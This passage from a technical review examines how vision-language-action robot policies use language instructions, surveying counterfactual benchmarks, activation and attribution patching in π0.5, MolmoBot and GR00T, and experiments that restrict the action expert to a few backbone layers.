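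Every policy tested on both the goal suite and another suite has its lowest success rate on the goal suite. The goal suite's ten tasks share one scene, so the picture can't reveal which task the user wants, whereas in the other suites the objects or their arrangement can. A policy that always performed the same trained task, or chose one of the ten at random, would succeed in about 10 per cent of episodes, which is close to the observed rates of 0 to 12 per cent.

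Grant and colleagues conclude that policies need language only when vision is ambiguous, and that the order of the tasks is the same across models. The table supports this for the goal suite, but the order of the other suites varies between models. Without a prompt, π0.5 does better on the spatial suite than on the object suite, while OpenVLA-OFT does much worse on the spatial suite, so how much a policy can infer from a scene depends partly on what it has learned.

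OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96 per cent of episodes on the object suite with an empty prompt, so it doesn't need the instruction there. SmolVLA failed completely on the same test, but this doesn't show that it uses the instruction's meaning, because an empty prompt is also an unfamiliar input that may disrupt it. SmolVLA also failed with a one-token prompt and with an irrelevant one, but succeeded in 11 of 12 episodes with the true instruction. A different SmolVLA checkpoint, trained for the simulated benchmark MetaWorld, succeeded 82 per cent of the time on easy tasks with no prompt and 85 per cent with one. Sensitivity to the prompt therefore depends on the training and the tasks as well as the architecture.

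Swapping the object's name keeps the prompt's familiar form. With the wrong object named in the prompt, X-VLA still succeeded in 60 to 90 per cent of episodes on the object suite but in only 4 to 10 per cent on the goal suite. GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 50 per cent on the object suite and 0 per cent on the goal suite.

### Why a revealing scene hides the use of language

If a kitchen scene appears in training with only one task, a policy that reads the instruction and one that ignores it will behave identically in that scene. High success can't distinguish them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, express the problem with Bayes' rule,

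P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o),

where a is the action, o the observation and l the instruction. The first factor is the preference that the scene alone creates, and the second is how well the instruction fits each action.

Suppose the scene alone favours the apple over the banana by 95 to 5, and the instruction "pick up the banana" multiplies the odds of the banana by 10. The odds are then 50 to 95, so the policy chooses the banana only 34 per cent of the time. In a neutral scene, the same instruction would lead it to choose the banana 91 per cent of the time. The instruction changes the odds by the same factor in both scenes, but in the first the arm usually goes to the wrong object. So when a policy fails to follow an instruction, the instruction may still have had an effect inside the policy that is detectable by patching.

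*LangForce* (2026) measures how much a scene reveals about the instruction by testing how well a model predicts the instruction from the images alone, over 40,000 samples. The score is the negative log-likelihood, −ln P(l | o), of the instruction l given the images o. When ten tasks are equally likely in one scene, the correct score is −ln 0.1 = 2.3, while a scene that belongs to a single task gives 0. *LangForce* interprets a low score on the goal suite as overconfidence, since these images don't determine the task. But the instructions there follow templates such as "put the … on the …", whose predictable words lower a per-word average without revealing anything about the task. Scoring only the nouns that differ between tasks would be more informative.

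### Asking for a different task in a familiar scene

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to test policies in scenes where the image and the instruction suggest different tasks. It keeps LIBERO's layouts but assigns 50 new tasks that are possible in them. The four suites contain 15 tasks whose targets were previously background objects, 10 tasks with different target objects, 10 long tasks with new targets, and 15 tasks with objects absent from fine-tuning.

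They recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, which they call grounding, and whether the robot completed the requested task. They also recorded both outcomes for the task that the scene had in training. Together, these measures distinguish a policy that can't grasp an unfamiliar object from one that performs the old task, which a success rate alone can't do. The table gives averages over the four suites, in per cent. π0 is the predecessor of π0.5.

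| Policy | Touches requested object | Touches training object | Completes requested task | Completes training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

All three policies usually performed the task that had gone with the scene in training. The gripper may touch both objects in one episode, so the two touch rates can add up to more than 100 per cent, as they do for π0 on the background objects (70.9 and 37.1).

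Fang and colleagues mapped π0.5's grasps over 50 trials. With the training instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the training object. With a new instruction, they spread over both objects, and when the model received no instruction, most were again around the training object. Language thus had some influence, but often too little to override the scene.

Fang and colleagues then removed the training object from the scenes with background targets and kept the same instructions. This also creates counterfactual pairs, since the scenes differ in one object. The share of episodes in which π0.5 touched the requested object rose from 39.3 to 68.5 per cent, and its task completion rate rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. For OpenVLA-OFT, the touch rate rose from 6.8 to 31.9 per cent. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training object attracts the policy. The size of the improvement is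 harder to interpret, because a policy that ignored the instruction might also touch the requested object more often once the training object was gone. Running the reduced scenes with an empty prompt would show how often this happens.

In one experiment on a real arm, π0.5 was fine-tuned on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. The policy touched the correct cup in only 20 per cent of trials when instructed to pick up the left cup, and 30 per cent for the right. Identical cups make a clean pair because the shape and the grasp are the same and only the location differs. With ten trials per instruction, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 20 per cent result runs from 6 to 51 per cent.

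Fang and colleagues also use the difference between two inputs to correct the policy. At each step they predict one action chunk with the instruction and one without it, and execute

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without).

If a component is 0.2 without the instruction and 0.1 with it, a guidance scale ω of 1.5 gives 0.2 + 1.5 × (−0.1) = 0.05, which exaggerates the instruction's effect. Guidance raised π0.5's touch rate from 30.8 to 40.5 per cent and its success rate from 13.2 to 16.8 per cent without any further training. OpenVLA-OFT's touch rate rose only from 4.7 to 5.8 per cent. π0.5's improvement suggests that its response to the instruction often pointed towards the right object but was too small.

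### Pairs that mislead

Unequal token counts are easy to introduce by accident. In Wulff and Cangelosi's word list, "microwave" becomes "kitchen appliance" and "moka pot" becomes "stovetop coffee maker". This doesn't directly misalign their patches, because they replace activations at the action positions, whose number doesn't depend on the instruction. The same pairs would not work for patching the backbone position by position.

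An unnatural image edit adds an unintended difference between the two inputs. A banana pasted over an apple may lack a shadow or have a visible edge, and the policy may react to that. Editing one camera's image but not the other's makes the two views inconsistent. Physically swapping the objects, or moving them in the simulator and rendering both views again, avoids these problems. A useful control is to edit the image without changing its meaning, such as by pasting the apple back over itself, and check that the action stays the same.

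Some changes unavoidably alter more than one thing. Replacing "mug" with "umbrella" changes the requested object and also makes the task impossible, so a large effect could come from either. Removing the whole instruction changes the object, the verb and the length. Comparison A also changes two factors, but B and C change them one at a time.

According to *CounterAlign* (2026), the robustness benchmark LIBERO-PRO has separate categories for changes to the appearance of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction and the task itself. New positions and tasks should change the action, but new wording should not. Changing an object's appearance should not affect which object the policy chooses unless the instruction mentions the changed feature. These categories could supply pairs for patching, but only where the policy can handle the altered input. Grant and colleagues cite LIBERO-PRO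 results in which small position changes reduced π0.5's success rate to at most 38 per cent, and instructions for untrained tasks reduced it to about zero on every suite.

The exchanged objects have to be visible at the chosen timestep. If the hand already hides the apple from the wrist camera, exchanging the apple and the banana may hardly change that camera's image, and patching its tokens will appear to have no effect. *Causal Analysis* avoids this by using only the first timestep. Wulff and Cangelosi sampled steps from throughout the recorded episodes, so at some steps the robot may already be carrying the original object. A new object name in the instruction then conflicts with what the arm is doing as well as with the old instruction, and the correct response is unclear. Splitting the results by task phase would show whether they differ at these steps.

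Finally, a pair is useless for patching if the policy fails on both inputs, for example by knocking over the apple when asked for either object. A policy that performs the training task under both instructions is harder to notice, because it succeeds on one of them. On LIBERO-CF, π0.5 performs the training task more often than it follows the new request. A researcher could still use such scenes by removing the training object, or by choosing two requests that the policy has been shown to follow from the same starting state.

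## Patching activations in the backbone and where the action expert reads it

Activation patching copies chosen activations from the donor run into the recipient run and measures how the predicted movement changes. Language-model researchers, who also call it causal tracing or interchange intervention, have used the method for years, and most of the pitfalls they found apply to robots too.

### One patch, step by step

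*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a six-step procedure for language models. The steps below adapt it to a VLA with an action expert.

1. Choose a counterfactual pair, a layer and a set of token positions, for example the noun's position at layer 5.
2. Run the policy on the donor's input ("pick up the banana") and save the activations at that layer and position.
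3. Run it on the recipient's input ("pick up the apple") with the same generation noise and no edit, and save the action chunk.
4. Run the recipient's input again with the same noise. When the computation reaches layer 5, overwrite the noun's vector with the donor's, then let the remaining computation proceed normally.
5. Convert the chunks to hand positions and calculate E and the displacement.
6. Repeat with the donor and recipient exchanged, with other noise draws and pairs, and at the other layers and positions.

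If the pair differs only in its instructions, the donor run can also serve as the reference run for E. Otherwise, E requires a separate reference run.

Language-model studies normalise their results in a similar way. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the logit difference, the model's score for one answer minus its score for another. Suppose "Paris" scores 4 higher than "Rome" in the donor run, 2 lower in the recipient run and 1 higher after the patch. The patch has then closed (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5 of the gap between the two runs.

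An E of 0.5 is harder to interpret. If the apple is 20 cm to the left and the banana 20 cm to the right, a hand that moves straight ahead and reaches neither object scores 0.5. The average is also 0.5 if the hand goes to the banana in half the runs and to the apple in the rest. Plotting E for each run would distinguish these cases.

### Two places to patch

A backbone patch replaces vectors in the backbone's residual stream at one layer. Later backbone layers compute from the altered vectors, so the change can reach the action expert through every connection from that layer onwards. An interface patch replaces only what selected blocks of the action expert receive from the backbone, leaving the backbone's computation unchanged.

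Suppose a backbone has four layers. Layer 1 represents the requested object, layer 2 computes its location, and the action expert reads that location only at layer 3. The table shows the effect of copying the activations at all token positions from a run that requests the other object.

| Patched layer | Backbone patch | Interface patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arm changes target | No effect |
| 2 | Arm changes target | No effect |
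| 3 | Arm changes target | Arm changes target |
| 4 | No effect | No effect |

Patching the backbone shows where information can still influence the action, and patching the interface shows where the action expert reads that information. Interface patching is a form of path patching, a technique from language-model research in which a patch directly affects only a chosen component.

The activations that an interface patch has to replace depend on the model. In MolmoBot, the action expert has as many layers as the backbone, and each expert layer cross-attends to the features of the matching backbone layer (*MolmoB0T*, 2026), so the patch replaces those features. *MolmoAct2* (2026) instead passes the backbone's attention keys and values to the expert, so the patch has to replace those rather than the residual stream.

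In π0.5, the action tokens also read keys and values from the backbone, and the policy can reuse a stored copy of them at every denoising step. Editing this copy after the backbone has finished creates an interface patch that lasts for the whole chunk. Making the same edit while the backbone is still running could create a backbone patch instead. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) explains that the keys also depend on each token's position because π0.5 uses rotary position embeddings. A key copied to a different position may therefore encode the wrong position.

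The released MolmoBot code recomputes the expert's keys and values in each of its ten denoising passes. A hook that replaces them only in the first pass would leave the recipient's own keys and values in the other nine, and the measured effect would probably be too small.

### Restoring and disrupting a behaviour

Patching can restore a behaviour or disrupt it. For example, a robot arm might reach for an apple when the instruction is "pick up the apple" but fail to reach it when the prompt is empty. Copying activations from the successful run into the failed one, which language-model researchers call denoising, tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the reach. Copying from the failed run into the successful one, called noising, tests whether the activations being replaced were necessary to maintain it.

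Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests, restoring an activation and disrupting one, are not symmetric. Suppose the arm reaches the apple only if token positions P and Q both carry the right information. Restoring P alone fails because Q is still wrong, but disrupting P alone stops the reach. If P and Q instead each hold a copy of the apple's location and one copy is enough, restoring P alone brings back the reach, but disrupting P alone doesn't stop it because Q still holds a copy.

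| How the network uses P and Q | Restoring P alone | Disrupting P alone |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect | Reach fails |
| Either is enough | Reach returns | No effect |

A network may also compensate for damage. In some language models, when researchers disable one attention head, others take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so a head that contributes 10 units to the correct answer's score would appear to contribute only 3. A component can therefore be important even if disrupting it has little effect.

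If patching layer 20 restores the reach, this shows that the copied activations are enough for the rest of the model to produce it, but layer 20 may not have computed the target. The vectors at layer 20 already contain the results of the first 19 layers, so copying them can restore the reach even if the essential computation happened at layer 8.

With an apple and a banana, both runs are valid, so a patch removes one target and supplies another. An E near 1 shows that the copied activations are sufficient to set the new target. If the network holds two copies of the location and the patch replaces only one, the copies conflict, and the arm may go to either object or somewhere between them. A researcher can test whether a site is enough by itself to preserve the original target by patching everything except that site.

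### Where the action expert reads the backbone

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* applies both kinds of patch to MolmoBot, MolmoAct2 and π0.5. The study used 13 object pairs in two layouts each (26 scenes) and eight noise seeds, and ran more than 775,000 patches across the three models.

The interface experiment tested every connection between the backbone and the action expert, and every window of three neighbouring connections. MolmoBot and MolmoAct2 have 36 connections each and π0.5 has 18, which makes 90 single connections and 84 windows. The experiment patched each of these 174 sites 416 times in comparison B, where only the instruction differs, and 416 times in comparison C, where only the layout differs, for a total of 144,768 patches. The table shows the highest average E for each model.

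| Policy | Best single connection | Best window of three |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Over 0.50 | Close to 0.70 |
| π0.5 | Over 0.35 | Over 0.70 |
| MolmoAct2 | Nearly 0.30 | Over 0.40 |

In each model, the connections with strong effects lie in a narrow band of middle-to-late layers, and most other connections have little effect on their own. MolmoBot's band centres on layer 24. *Causal Analysis* calls the band in each model the action-conditioning interface and concludes that one to three adjacent layers account for most of the conditioning. The results support this better for MolmoBot and π0.5 than for MolmoAct2, whose best window of layers moves the hand less than halfway.

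Patching a window of several layers together can also make a peak look sharper than it is. In a language model, Zhang and Nanda found that joint patches of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as summing the single-layer effects. They suggest that a joint patch may stop the original information from flowing between the patched layers, or that several layers may perform one computation together. They recommend starting with single layers and attributing a window's effect to the whole window.

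This matters most for π0.5, where the best window has about twice the effect of the best single connection. If the two neighbouring connections each contributed 0.175, addition would explain the result (0.35 + 0.175 + 0.175 = 0.70). If they contributed much less, the layers would be interacting, and neither their individual effects nor the joint peak would measure how much any one layer contributes.

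The study also ran the reverse test, patching every connection except one, or all except a window of three, and leaving the excluded connections with the recipient's original information. Leaving the strongest connections unpatched greatly reduced the redirection of the arm, but an appreciable effect remained. The other connections can therefore move the arm when they all change together, even though most do little individually.

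### What the expert receives there

A patch at the interface could redirect the arm by transferring the target's location, the requested object or the layout of the scene. Comparison A helps to distinguish the first possibility from the other two, because in that comparison a patch should redirect the arm if it transfers only the request or only the layout, but not if it transfers the target's location.

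In comparison A, |E| was at most 0.022 for every patch, whether of a single connection or a window, in all three models. The patches do work, because the same ones redirect the arm in B and C. Comparison A is also a check for damage, because if inserting foreign activations merely disrupted the action expert, the arm should often have strayed in A too. However, E detects only movement along the line between the two reaches, so it would be useful to report the arm's displacement in comparison A as well.

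The null result still has two possible explanations. The expert may receive the target location itself. Or, because these patches replace all token positions at once, it may receive both the donor's object and the donor's layout and compute the same location from them.

To separate these explanations, *Causal Analysis* patched one group of positions at a time in the backbone at the interface layers. In comparison A, patching the image tokens, the noun or all the text gave |E| of at most 0.05. If the noun still supplied the object, or the image tokens supplied the layout, patching that group alone would have redirected the arm. In comparisons B and C, patches at the same layers gave effects of 0.42 to 0.88.

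By those layers, neither the noun positions nor the image positions alone supply an object or a layout that redirects the arm. This strongly supports the claim that the expert receives a location. But the text positions after the noun could hold the object and the layout separately, and patching all the text would then transfer both. Repeating comparison A with smaller groups of text tokens would test this.

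### From layout and noun to location

Patching earlier backbone layers shows how the location arises. The table summarises the main effects. Each site's role is inferred from the pattern across the three comparisons.

| Patched site | A: both changed | B: instruction changed | C: layout changed | Information transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early image tokens | Redirects | No effect | Redirects | Layout |
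| Early noun token | Redirects | Redirects | Little effect (MolmoAct2) | Requested object |
| Later text tokens | Little effect | Redirects | Redirects | Target location |
| Middle-layer image tokens, π0.5 | Declines with depth | Redirects | Redirects | Target location |

In the early layers, copying the image tokens of a single dominant camera brings E close to 1 in comparisons A and C. The dominant camera is the exterior one in MolmoAct2 and the wrist camera in MolmoBot and π0.5. The arm follows this camera even though the patched run contains two incompatible layouts, the donor's from the dominant camera and the recipient's from the other. A researcher who patched only the exterior camera in π0.5 could wrongly conclude that image tokens carry little layout information.

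By contrast, copying the vector for the noun "banana" at an early layer makes the model reach for the banana in the recipient's scene, even if the donor's banana was on the other side. The copied vector therefore specifies which object to reach for, and the rest of the network locates it. The effect is weaker when the vector is copied at deeper layers.

Later text tokens affect the arm's movement through information they receive from the image. In comparison C, both runs have the same instruction, so the text vectors start out identical. By the middle layers they differ because they have received information from different pictures, and copying them from the donor run sends the arm to the donor's target location. Copying them has little effect in comparison A, where the target location is the same in both runs.

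Because the image tokens in MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot can't attend to the instruction, they can represent where the apple and the banana are but not which one the user wants. Only later positions can combine the objects' locations with the instruction. Patching the backbone has almost no effect once the action expert has read the combined information, with |E| below 0.001 in MolmoAct2 from layer 27 onwards and below 0.005 in MolmoBot from layer 29 onwards.

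π0.5's mask lets an image token that shows the banana also take in the word "banana". In comparison B, both runs start from identical pictures, yet copying image tokens from the middle layers redirects the arm, so the image tokens at those layers must hold information from the instruction. Their declining effect in A and continued effect in C suggest that this information is the target location, not just the object's name.

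The knockout results of Shi and colleagues point to the same route in π0.5, from the instruction through the image positions to the action.

*Causal Analysis* attributes the difference between the models mainly to the backbone's architecture, especially its attention mask. MolmoBot and MolmoAct2 show similar patterns even though one learned from simulated demonstrations and the other from real ones, and their experts connect to the backbone differently. But both build on versions of Molmo2, so their shared pretraining could contribute to the similarity. Training the same backbone with each mask would separate the effect of the mask from that of pretraining.

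Each pair has only two target positions, so the experiments can't show whether the copied activations encode coordinates, "left", or a plan for moving the arm to that side.

### Four tokens that keep most of the effect

The later text tokens in MolmoAct2 include the instruction, fixed wording about the robot's state and the requested output, and a final readout token that marks where the action output begins. Patching all the text has a stronger effect than patching the readout token alone, whose influence peaks around layers 22 and 23. Before those layers, other token positions must hold the location.

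The study searched 79 text tokens for small groups that retain most of the effect in comparison C. It used a greedy search, which first chooses the token with the largest effect, then repeatedly adds the one that improves the joint effect most. Reaching four tokens this way takes 79 + 78 + 77 + 76 = 310 tests, whereas testing every group of four would take about 1.5 million, though the greedy search may miss a better combination. The search stopped once a group kept at least 75 per cent of the effect of patching all 79.

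At layer 18, four tokens kept 89 per cent:

- the noun that names the target
- the full stop after the task sentence
- the word "The" that follows it
- the word "the" in "the current state of the robot".

The percentage is relative to the effect of patching all the text tokens. For instance, if patching all 79 gave an E of 0.80, patching these four would give 0.71.

The noun's presence shows that a token's role can change with depth. Both runs in comparison C name the same object, so at layer 18 the noun's position must carry information about the scene as well as the object's identity. The other three tokens mean almost nothing on their own, but they come after the picture and the noun and can receive information from both.

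The groups change quickly from layer to layer. At layers 19 to 21, it took ten or eleven tokens to keep 76 or 77 per cent, including the readout token and words from the question about the action. At layer 22, the readout token and four tokens at sentence boundaries were enough to keep 77 per cent. Information about the location seems to spread over more positions before it concentrates at the readout token. *Causal Analysis* suggests that the network computes the location in these layers, but patching shows only that the information is available there.

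The selected groups generalised across noise seeds, keeping 76 to 89 per cent of the effect on the seed used for the search and 72 to 90 per cent on three others. All these tests used the same 13 object pairs, however, so new objects would be a stronger test. Removing any one token from a group reduced the retained effect to below 75 per cent, which shows that each member contributes to that group, but other groups might also work. The remaining 75 tokens at layer 18 could also hold the location, and patching them while leaving the four selected tokens unchanged would test this.

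### Rebuilding MolmoBot around the band

If the action expert depends mainly on a few connections, a policy with only those connections should still work. *Causal Analysis* tested this by removing cross-attention layers from MolmoBot. Some versions were trained in full from the pretrained vision-language model, with 200,000 steps on single frames and 50,000 more with a past frame added. Others started from the released policy and were trained for 50,000 steps to adapt to the missing connections.

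Each policy attempted the same 3,000 simulated episodes, 1,000 for each type of task. The table gives success rates in per cent. For the two placing tasks, an episode counts as a success if it reaches the goal at any moment.

| Connections kept | Training | Pick | Pick and place | Place next to | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 | Released policy | 62.0 | 57.4 | 21.2 | 46.9 |
| Layers 23–25 | Full | 57.7 | 59.2 | 23.3 | 46.7 |
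| Layer 24 | Full | 63.0 | 53.0 | 20.8 | 45.6 |
| Layers 23–25 | Adapted | 56.8 | 55.4 | 23.1 | 45.1 |
| Layer 24 | Adapted | 54.7 | 54.0 | 24.9 | 44.5 |
| Layer 12 | Adapted | 25.7 | 20.9 | 6.9 | 17.8 |

With 3 of its 36 connections, the fully trained policy performs about as well on average as the original. The restricted policy also needs less computation, because the backbone can stop after layer 25 and the expert no longer processes the other 33 connections. The estimated number of operations per action chunk falls from 11.93 to 7.96 trillion, a 33 per cent reduction, and the time to produce a chunk on one H100 processor falls from 311 to 209 milliseconds.

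The version with only layer 12 is a control for the choice of layer. It reaches 17.8 per cent, against 44.5 per cent for layer 24 after the same 50,000 steps of adaptation, which is the fair comparison. A single arbitrary connection is not enough under that training budget.

However, the layer-12 policy may have failed because the backbone had done too little processing by that point, only a third of the way through. The released policy's expert had also learned to rely on later layers, and 50,000 steps may be too few to change this. Controls at layers 20 and 30, and a layer-12 policy with full training, would better test whether the patching peak identifies the best layer for the expert to read.

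Retraining also limits what the successful versions reveal about the original policy, because a network can learn during training to route information through whatever connections remain. *Drop-Then-Recovery*, which removes blocks from VLAs and then fine-tunes them, finds that their language backbones are highly redundant. A policy may therefore recover after losing parts that it previously used. MolmoBot's results show that an expert can work well with three well-chosen connections, but the evidence that the released policy relies mainly on them still comes from the patches.

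The main limitation of the patching study is that it examined only the first timestep. The expert might read different layers when it closes the gripper or places the object. The study cites the restricted policies' ability to complete whole tasks as partial evidence against very different interfaces in later phases. This ability shows that the chosen layers can support those phases after retraining, but testing whether the original policy uses the same layers while grasping would require patches at later timesteps.

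### The real-robot trial

The study then restricted the action expert of π0.5 to reading layers 14 to 16 of the backbone. It fine-tuned both this restricted policy and one with all 18 connections on DROID, a dataset of real robot demonstrations, and tested them on seven tabletop tasks.

| Task | Trials per policy | Successes, all 18 layers | Successes, layers 14–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit in basket | 25 | 22 | 22 |
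| Marker in mug | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Stack bowls | 15 | 8 | 11 |
| Screwdriver in bin | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Mug in bin | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Tape measure in bin | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Tennis ball in bin | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| All | 100 | 64 | 67 |

The restricted policy succeeded three more times in total, but 100 trials per policy are too few to rule out that it is 10 percentage points worse, because the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points. If the restricted policy were 10 points worse, it would still come out at least 3 points ahead in about 3 per cent of such experiments.

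A significance test gave p = 0.77, which means only that a difference of this size would be common between two equally good policies. The restricted policy gained five successes with the mug in the bin and lost five with the marker, and these changes cancel out in the total. With so few trials, it is hard to tell whether either change is real.

The clearest difference was in speed. Averaged over the seven tasks, the median time of a successful trial fell from 34.9 to 26.5 seconds (p = 0.01). Faster computation can't explain this, because the restriction reduces π0.5's estimated operations by only 5 per cent. Stacking bowls and moving the screwdriver account for about two-thirds of the reduction in time, and the original policy's medians for those tasks come from eight and five successful trials. *Causal Analysis* conjectures that layers 14 to 16 may be less prone to overfitting, which would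 make the restricted policy more robust. The experiment doesn't test this, but the shorter times suggest that the two policies carry out the tasks differently even where they succeed about equally often.

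## Patching inside the action expert and the gradient approximation

Patching the backbone shows what information reaches the action expert. To find out how the expert turns that information into movement, researchers patch the expert's layers, which run several times for every action chunk. With ten denoising steps, 18 layers and 50 action positions, π0.5 has 9,000 places to patch for one chunk. Exact patching needs a separate run for each place, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients first. In some models, though, these estimates are badly wrong.

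### Which denoising step to patch

A patch tests the instruction alone only if the donor and recipient have the same robot state and the same partly denoised chunk, since the predicted velocity depends on both. Sharing the starting noise guarantees the same chunk only at the first step. If the donor's instruction names the banana and the recipient's names the apple, the two chunks soon diverge. By the fifth step, the donor's activations reflect both its instruction and a chunk already half denoised into a motion toward the banana.

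A researcher can avoid this by giving both runs the same blend of noise and demonstrated action, as in training, and comparing one velocity prediction from each. This isolates the effect of the instruction but doesn't show how the patch changes the finished action, because later denoising steps may undo or amplify its effect.

Suppose the observation fully determines that one component of the action should be 0.6, and the noise starts it at −0.4. At each of ten steps of length 0.1, an ideal expert predicts the velocity needed to reach 0.6 in the time left. Without a patch, that velocity is always 1.0. A patch that raises it to 2.0 at the fifth step brings the component to 0.2 instead of 0.1. The expert then predicts 0.8 at each remaining step, and the component still ends at 0.6. The same patch at the last step would leave the component at 0.7, because no later step can correct it.

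Now suppose the hand may go to −1 or to 1, and both are equally common in the training data. An ideal expert moves towards whichever target is more likely given the partly denoised value. If a patch at the first step changes that value from −0.02 to 0.02, a shift of 0.04, the ten-step process ends at 1 instead of −1, a shift of 2.

A single-step patch therefore shows when a signal matters, and patching every step shows whether the signal can determine the chunk. In both cases the researcher should measure the action only after denoising finishes. An average over steps also depends on how often each step is sampled. π0's training, for example, samples the noisier steps more often (*π0*, 2024). All of π0's action tokens attend to each other, so a patch at one position can change every action in the chunk.

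### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Let M(a) be the measured outcome as a function of the activation a at one site, with the rest of the input taken from the recipient. If the donor's activation is a + δ, the exact effect of the patch is M(a + δ) − M(a). A Taylor expansion gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …,

where ∇M(a) is the gradient, the slope of M with respect to each entry of a, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced for language models, keeps only the first term. It assumes that the outcome follows a straight line from the recipient's activation to the donor's.

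The gradient approximation is fast because one backward pass computes the gradient at every site. The estimate for each site is the sum of the products of δ and the gradient there. The method takes one forward pass on each of the two inputs and one backward pass on the recipient. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes.

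For 18 layers and 50 positions, exact patching takes 902 forward passes, 900 for the patches and two for the unedited runs. Over 10,000 recorded steps, exact patching takes about 9 million passes, while the gradient estimate takes 40,000. If each patch covers a whole layer, exact patching takes only 20 passes per pair, five times as many as the estimate. These figures are for one velocity prediction. Estimating the effect on the finished chunk requires a backward pass through all the denoising steps.

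### Where the straight line fails

The gradient approximation can get the sign of a patch's effect wrong. In a simple example, a single activation a directly sets the predicted velocity, the correct velocity is 1.0, and the loss is (a − 1)². The activation is 0.9 in the recipient and 1.3 in the donor, so the patch raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.09, an exact effect of +0.08. The gradient at 0.9 is 2 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.2 and the change in activation, δ, is 0.4, so the estimated effect is −0.08. The omitted curvature term, ½ × 2 × 0.4² = 0.16, accounts for the whole error.

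Here the error comes entirely from squaring the loss. One can avoid it with a measure that is linear in the output, such as the predicted velocity's component along the direction from the recipient's prediction to the donor's. The network's nonlinearities can still cause errors, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify two ways these errors hide important sites.

One is saturation. If an action token gives 99.9 per cent of its attention to one position, a tiny change to its query hardly affects the weights, so the gradient is close to zero even though patching in the donor's query might move the attention elsewhere. The two-target example has the same problem, because the action stays at −1 until the patch is large enough to switch targets. The estimated effect is therefore about 0, while the exact effect is 2.

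The other is cancellation. Suppose a site raises the outcome by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. A 10 per cent error in estimating the effect through later layers, −0.99 instead of −0.9, would shrink the estimated total to 0.01 and make the site look unimportant.

The gradient approximation is more likely to be inaccurate for large replacements than for small ones. In GPT-2, Nanda found that it estimated patching effects well for attention head outputs but badly for whole residual streams. A residual-stream patch replaces everything at a position, and the normalisation before each layer makes the response depend on the size of the change relative to the stream.

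Even within one model, accuracy varies with the task. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the average error for the five components with the largest exact effects. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, this error was 7, 17 and 52 per cent of the range of exact effects on three tasks. The direction of the error also varies. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports estimates that were about twice the exact effects and only weakly correlated with them (R² = 0.27).

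Taking the gradient halfway between the two activations often makes the approximation more accurate. In the example, the gradient at the midpoint, 1.1, is 0.2, and multiplying it by the difference between the activations, 0.4, gives the exact effect of 0.08. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds that midpoint gradients come close to the exact effect in language models. However, each site needs its own midpoint run and backward pass, which takes more compute than patching that site exactly.

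### Changed instructions in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7

Wulff and Cangelosi applied attribution patching to the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using checkpoints fine-tuned on LIBERO's long tasks. They sampled 10,000 steps from 378 recorded episodes and compared the original instructions with their five types of altered instruction. They patched the output of each layer's attention block, after the projection that combines the heads and before the multilayer perceptron. Language enters both experts through attention, so patching there shows what each attention block contributes.

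The outcome was the flow-matching loss against the recorded demonstration. The table summarises the estimated effects.

| | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with the largest effects | The earliest, around 6, and after 12 | 0 to 10 |
| Peak for reversed directions | Layer 1 | Layers 3, 5 and 7 |
| Verbs or nouns | Verbs slightly stronger | Nouns stronger |
| Naming an absent object | Weaker than changing the verb | About the same as a synonym |
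| Empty instruction | Strong | Strongest change in the late layers |

GR00T N1.7 was more sensitive overall. Its estimated effects alternated from layer to layer and were higher in the layers that follow cross-attention. They also spiked at layer 5, just after layer 4 brings in language. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that masking the instruction causes this spike, but they present the link to architecture as a hypothesis.

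Replacing "mug" with "umbrella" affected GR00T about as much as replacing it with "cup". The policy may be reacting to unfamiliar wording in both cases, or it may rely on the scene instead when it can't find an umbrella. The loss doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Some late layers in both models have negative effects. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that later components may compensate for the altered input. The signs are hard to interpret, however, because the paper's formula describes inserting original activations into the altered run, while its description of the experiment has altered activations inserted into the original run.

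The study fixed the random seed but processed the original and altered instructions in one batch, and random generators normally give each member of a batch different noise. Unless the code explicitly used the same noise and denoising time for both instructions, the patches would also have carried activations computed for a different noisy action chunk. This could make unrelated instruction changes look alike, as most of them do in GR00T's layers 1 to 7. Patching between two copies of the same instruction would show whether this happened.

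### How well the estimates matched exact patches

Wulff and Cangelosi then ran exact patching on a selection of layers. In GR00T N1.7, the estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.946 and a rank correlation of 0.972. In π0.5, the correlations were 0.089 and 0.097, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

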